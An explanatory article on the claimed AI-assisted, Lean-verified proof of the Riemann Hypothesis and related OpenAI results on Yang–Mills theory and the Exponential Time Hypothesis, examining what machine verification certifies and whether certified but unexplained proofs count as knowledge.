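On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, though nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, 17 million lines with no comments, and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages, which would take a referee about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day, and he chose not to publish it.

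A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against four criteria. Kevin Buzzard had set these out eight days before the announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for readers who wonder what a Lean check is worth when a model wrote the code:

1. The formal statement means the same as the informal one.
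2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not another.
4. The proof is valid.

### Reading the statement

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. It compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it.

Mathlib's formal Riemann Hypothesis is almost as short. Here are its parts, in order:

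| Part of the Lean statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | at which the zeta function equals zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | except −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and except 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of s is 1/2 |

Without the third row the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. The fourth row excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean still has to assign it some value, as it does for x / 0.

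The last thing to check is the definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed this theory in Mathlib, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with such proofs. The formal hypothesis was also in Mathlib before Alpöge had a proof, so he couldn't have shaped it to suit one.

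Maier reports that Alpöge's theorem, combined with an existing formalisation, yields Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where γ is about 0.577. For 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. For 5,040 itself they add up to 19,344, which is over the limit of about 19,237. Mathematicians already knew that Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, so someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can check the theorem's meaning by reading a statement about divisors and logarithms instead.

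Other famous theorems are much harder to read in Lean. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is evidence because mathematicians already believe the classification, and a garbled version would most likely be false.

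### Compiling 17 million lines

Compiling a very large library takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the code until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, according to the communities' statement, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks he ran at MIT on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out a doctored Mathlib. Maier adds that a second build, in a sandbox with no network connection, produced the same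 export.

A proof that builds successfully can still contain gaps or extra assumptions, so Sutherland listed the axioms behind the archive's five main theorems. These are the Riemann Hypothesis and four theorems about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. All five use only Lean's three standard axioms. The listing also rules out the trick behind Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which still allows that trick.

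### Matching the theorem to the statement

A library could define the Riemann Hypothesis correctly but prove something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves, and both tools found that the two match.

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts shows why this check matters. According to Buzzard, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper might well assume it does.

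### Running the checkers

The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes of plain data. Sutherland's log stood like this at 22:05 UTC on 20 November. (A thread is one of several streams of work that a computer runs at once.)

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, replaying each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
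| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a raised step limit | Finished about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel, on the full export | No verdict | Still running on one thread |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed, kernels unfinished | Still running |

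Older copies of con-leche and con-ron, a related checker, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they don't support one of its types. By 22 November con-ron had accepted it too, according to Maier.

The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier writes that this run was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. Perhaps the statement counted the module-by-module replay, which used the same kernel. The discrepancy matters little, because nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the full export. The delay doesn't suggest a problem either, because the official kernel might need three days on one thread. It takes about twice as long as nanoda on Mathlib, and nanoda used at most 37 hours of thread time on the export.

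An article in Hindustan Times says that having one computer check another's work "sounds worryingly circular", but that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is only partly reassuring, because Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. Some of Alpöge's code also skips Lean's usual front-end checks, as the Collatz file did, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard.

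Better reasons for confidence are that Lean 4.33.1 includes the August repairs to the kernel, and that a formal soundness proof, which takes set theory for granted, covers both con-leche and con-ron. That guarantee still depends on the compiler, the hardware and whatever checked the soundness proof.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped run the checkers as well as write the proof. He published the logs, data and commands, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the runs without building anything. He told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", Maier reports. No check had rejected the proof by then, though Buzzard was still waiting for the full Comparator run.

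Understanding AI writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs at once. Even if the proof is correct, the hypothesis would remain unproved if the formal statement meant something else, which only people can rule out. The statement is short enough for many people to have read it.

### What the certificate left open

Alpöge wrote that he was publishing "a complete argument" although he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, Mint reports. He expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and he plans a proper write-up and talks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has posted a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

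People may get a readable proof from elsewhere. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. The draft has not been machine-checked, so a gap could invalidate Masullo's argument, though the Riemann Hypothesis would still stand.

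The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk, its rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians worldwide generally accept it. Alpöge has released a note and code on his own website, so the two years have presumably not begun.

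Alpöge's own account is the only evidence of how he and Claude divided the work. He describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method for proving a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that have the same root many times, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the method with a chain of theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function on one group into a function on another. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude also suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge admits limited mastery of some of the mathematics.

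Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he made the announcement a day after the company's stock-market debut. In his note, he says the cynical reading of this timing is false. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about who had which idea, but it does not affect whether nanoda accepts the file.

Anthropic handled an earlier result about the zeta function's zeros differently. Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the argument while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

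### Yang–Mills: a theorem that was "a bit too weak"

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem asks for proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, OpenAI had the prose proof by 9 September but waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October.

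OpenAI gave the material to five external physicists, chaired by David Gross. They focused on the Lean version, checking that its definitions and problem statements match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They released about a million lines of Lean but held back the 1,147-page prose proof, which, Mint reports, they "do not claim to fully understand".

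Their later account, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains why this took two weeks when the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. The theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier work. A proof checker would have detected neither problem, since the weaker theorem was presumably just as valid logically and checkers do not assess credit.

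Woit argues that the theorem still doesn't answer the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description, by Edward Witten and Arthur Jaffe, who is one of the five committee members: "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution". The description allows an exception if other techniques establish properties such as the mass gap.

A compactness argument can show that some selection of terms from a sequence approaches a limit, without showing that every selection approaches the same one. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … never settles down, but because it stays between −1 and 1, some selection of its terms must. Taking every other term gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on where you start. Similarly, a physicist can construct a field theory in a finite box, let the box grow, and show that some selection of boxes leads to a limit,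 which may not be unique. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI's paper itself notes that it proves neither a unique limit nor a mass gap.

Woit has the stronger argument about the prize, since the official text is explicit and the paper acknowledges the missing pieces. It is harder to accept his calling the whole result a "publicity stunt". Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though he guessed that the mass gap is still far off.

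The committee's secrecy also drew complaints. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI called for immediate release, and on 25 November the committee published everything it still held, including material on two further theories, and marked each item as unassessed. OpenAI had described one of the theories as a "unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that it has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. He calls the committee's assessments of the two theories "highly incomplete".

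### The Exponential Time Hypothesis: a proof against expectation

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, and most physicists took the existence of Yang–Mills theory for granted. OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also announced on 26 October, contradicts what most computer scientists had assumed for about 25 years.

The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. A formula contains n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions with three options each, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. With 1,000 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, assignments to try. Cleverer methods can take fewer steps, but the hypothesis is that for some number c above 1, no method can solve every puzzle in fewer than cⁿ steps. If c were 1.3, a puzzle with 1,000 variables could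 need about 10¹¹⁴ steps.

Refuting the hypothesis requires a method that, for every c above 1, takes fewer than cⁿ steps once the number of variables n is large enough. A method taking 2^√n steps would qualify, and would need about 3.3 billion steps for 1,000 variables. OpenAI reports an algorithm that meets this requirement and also counts the solutions. It is still slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

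Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI published both versions. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. All three have written that nobody should take their involvement as certification.

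*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), the latest report on the review, described it as still pending on 7 November. Anthropic also claims a disproof. If the two companies worked separately and wrote their own formal statements, each result supports the other.

How much a Lean proof should change an expert's mind depends on what the expert believed beforehand and on how reliable the whole check is, including the reading of the statement. Suppose an expert thought the hypothesis had a 10% chance of being false.

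| An accepted disproof is this many times likelier if the hypothesis is false | The expert's new estimate that it is false |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A figure of 10 may be fair if nobody has read the formal statement carefully, but 1,000 seems low once several experts have read it and several kernels have accepted the proof. A machine check can therefore overturn a widespread belief, but how quickly depends on people reading the statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even a machine-checked proof needs this reading.

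By Buzzard's argument about the classification of finite simple groups, a successful proof of a theorem that people believe suggests that the formal statement is right. By the same reasoning, a successful proof of a claim that people disbelieve is a reason to suspect the statement. A formal disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, has to define what counts as one step of an algorithm, and a careless definition could make the disproof too easy. If multiplying two numbers of any length counted as one step, a program could pack a vast number of variable assignments into one enormous number and test them together. The reviewers need to look for that kind of flaw, and people who know the subject can do so without following the proof.

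Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast solution. A disproof wouldn't show that those problems are easy, because they could still be hard for other reasons. OpenAI claims only that the result "reopens questions" about how much faster such tasks could become, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

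The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that the three reviewers reacted differently to the claim. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated, and Paturi was surprised. Impagliazzo was uneasy. He would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, and he worries that people will end up mainly verifying what AI discovers.

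### Does a certificate count as knowledge?

The case for accepting the proof is that mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and once it is certified, their conclusions follow in one step, with no understanding of theta lifts required. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, though usually because someone else has read them.

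The objection is that a mathematical proof should explain as well as convince. Maier describes mathematics as a body of explanations that others can build on, and a checker cannot supply those. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge's proof may contain either, but Understanding AI considers the proof too long and rough to tell yet. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said the Yang–Mills result gave certainty without clarity.

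Both sides can be right because they value different things, and how much each matters depends on the problem. Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, so knowing that it is true tells them little, and most of what they hoped to learn is in an argument that nobody has mastered. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, knowing that it is true would itself be news. Certification can also do harm if it makes people less willing to explain the proofs. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained of nearly impenetrable papers and an illusion of progress, and that Buzzard told them the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

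Models may also do some of the explaining. Woit writes that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to derive prose accounts from it. Lean checks the code, but not whether these accounts describe it faithfully. A model that misreads a lemma could produce a fluent explanation of an argument that the code doesn't contain. A similar mismatch occurred in the opposite direction with the Navier–Stokes proof.
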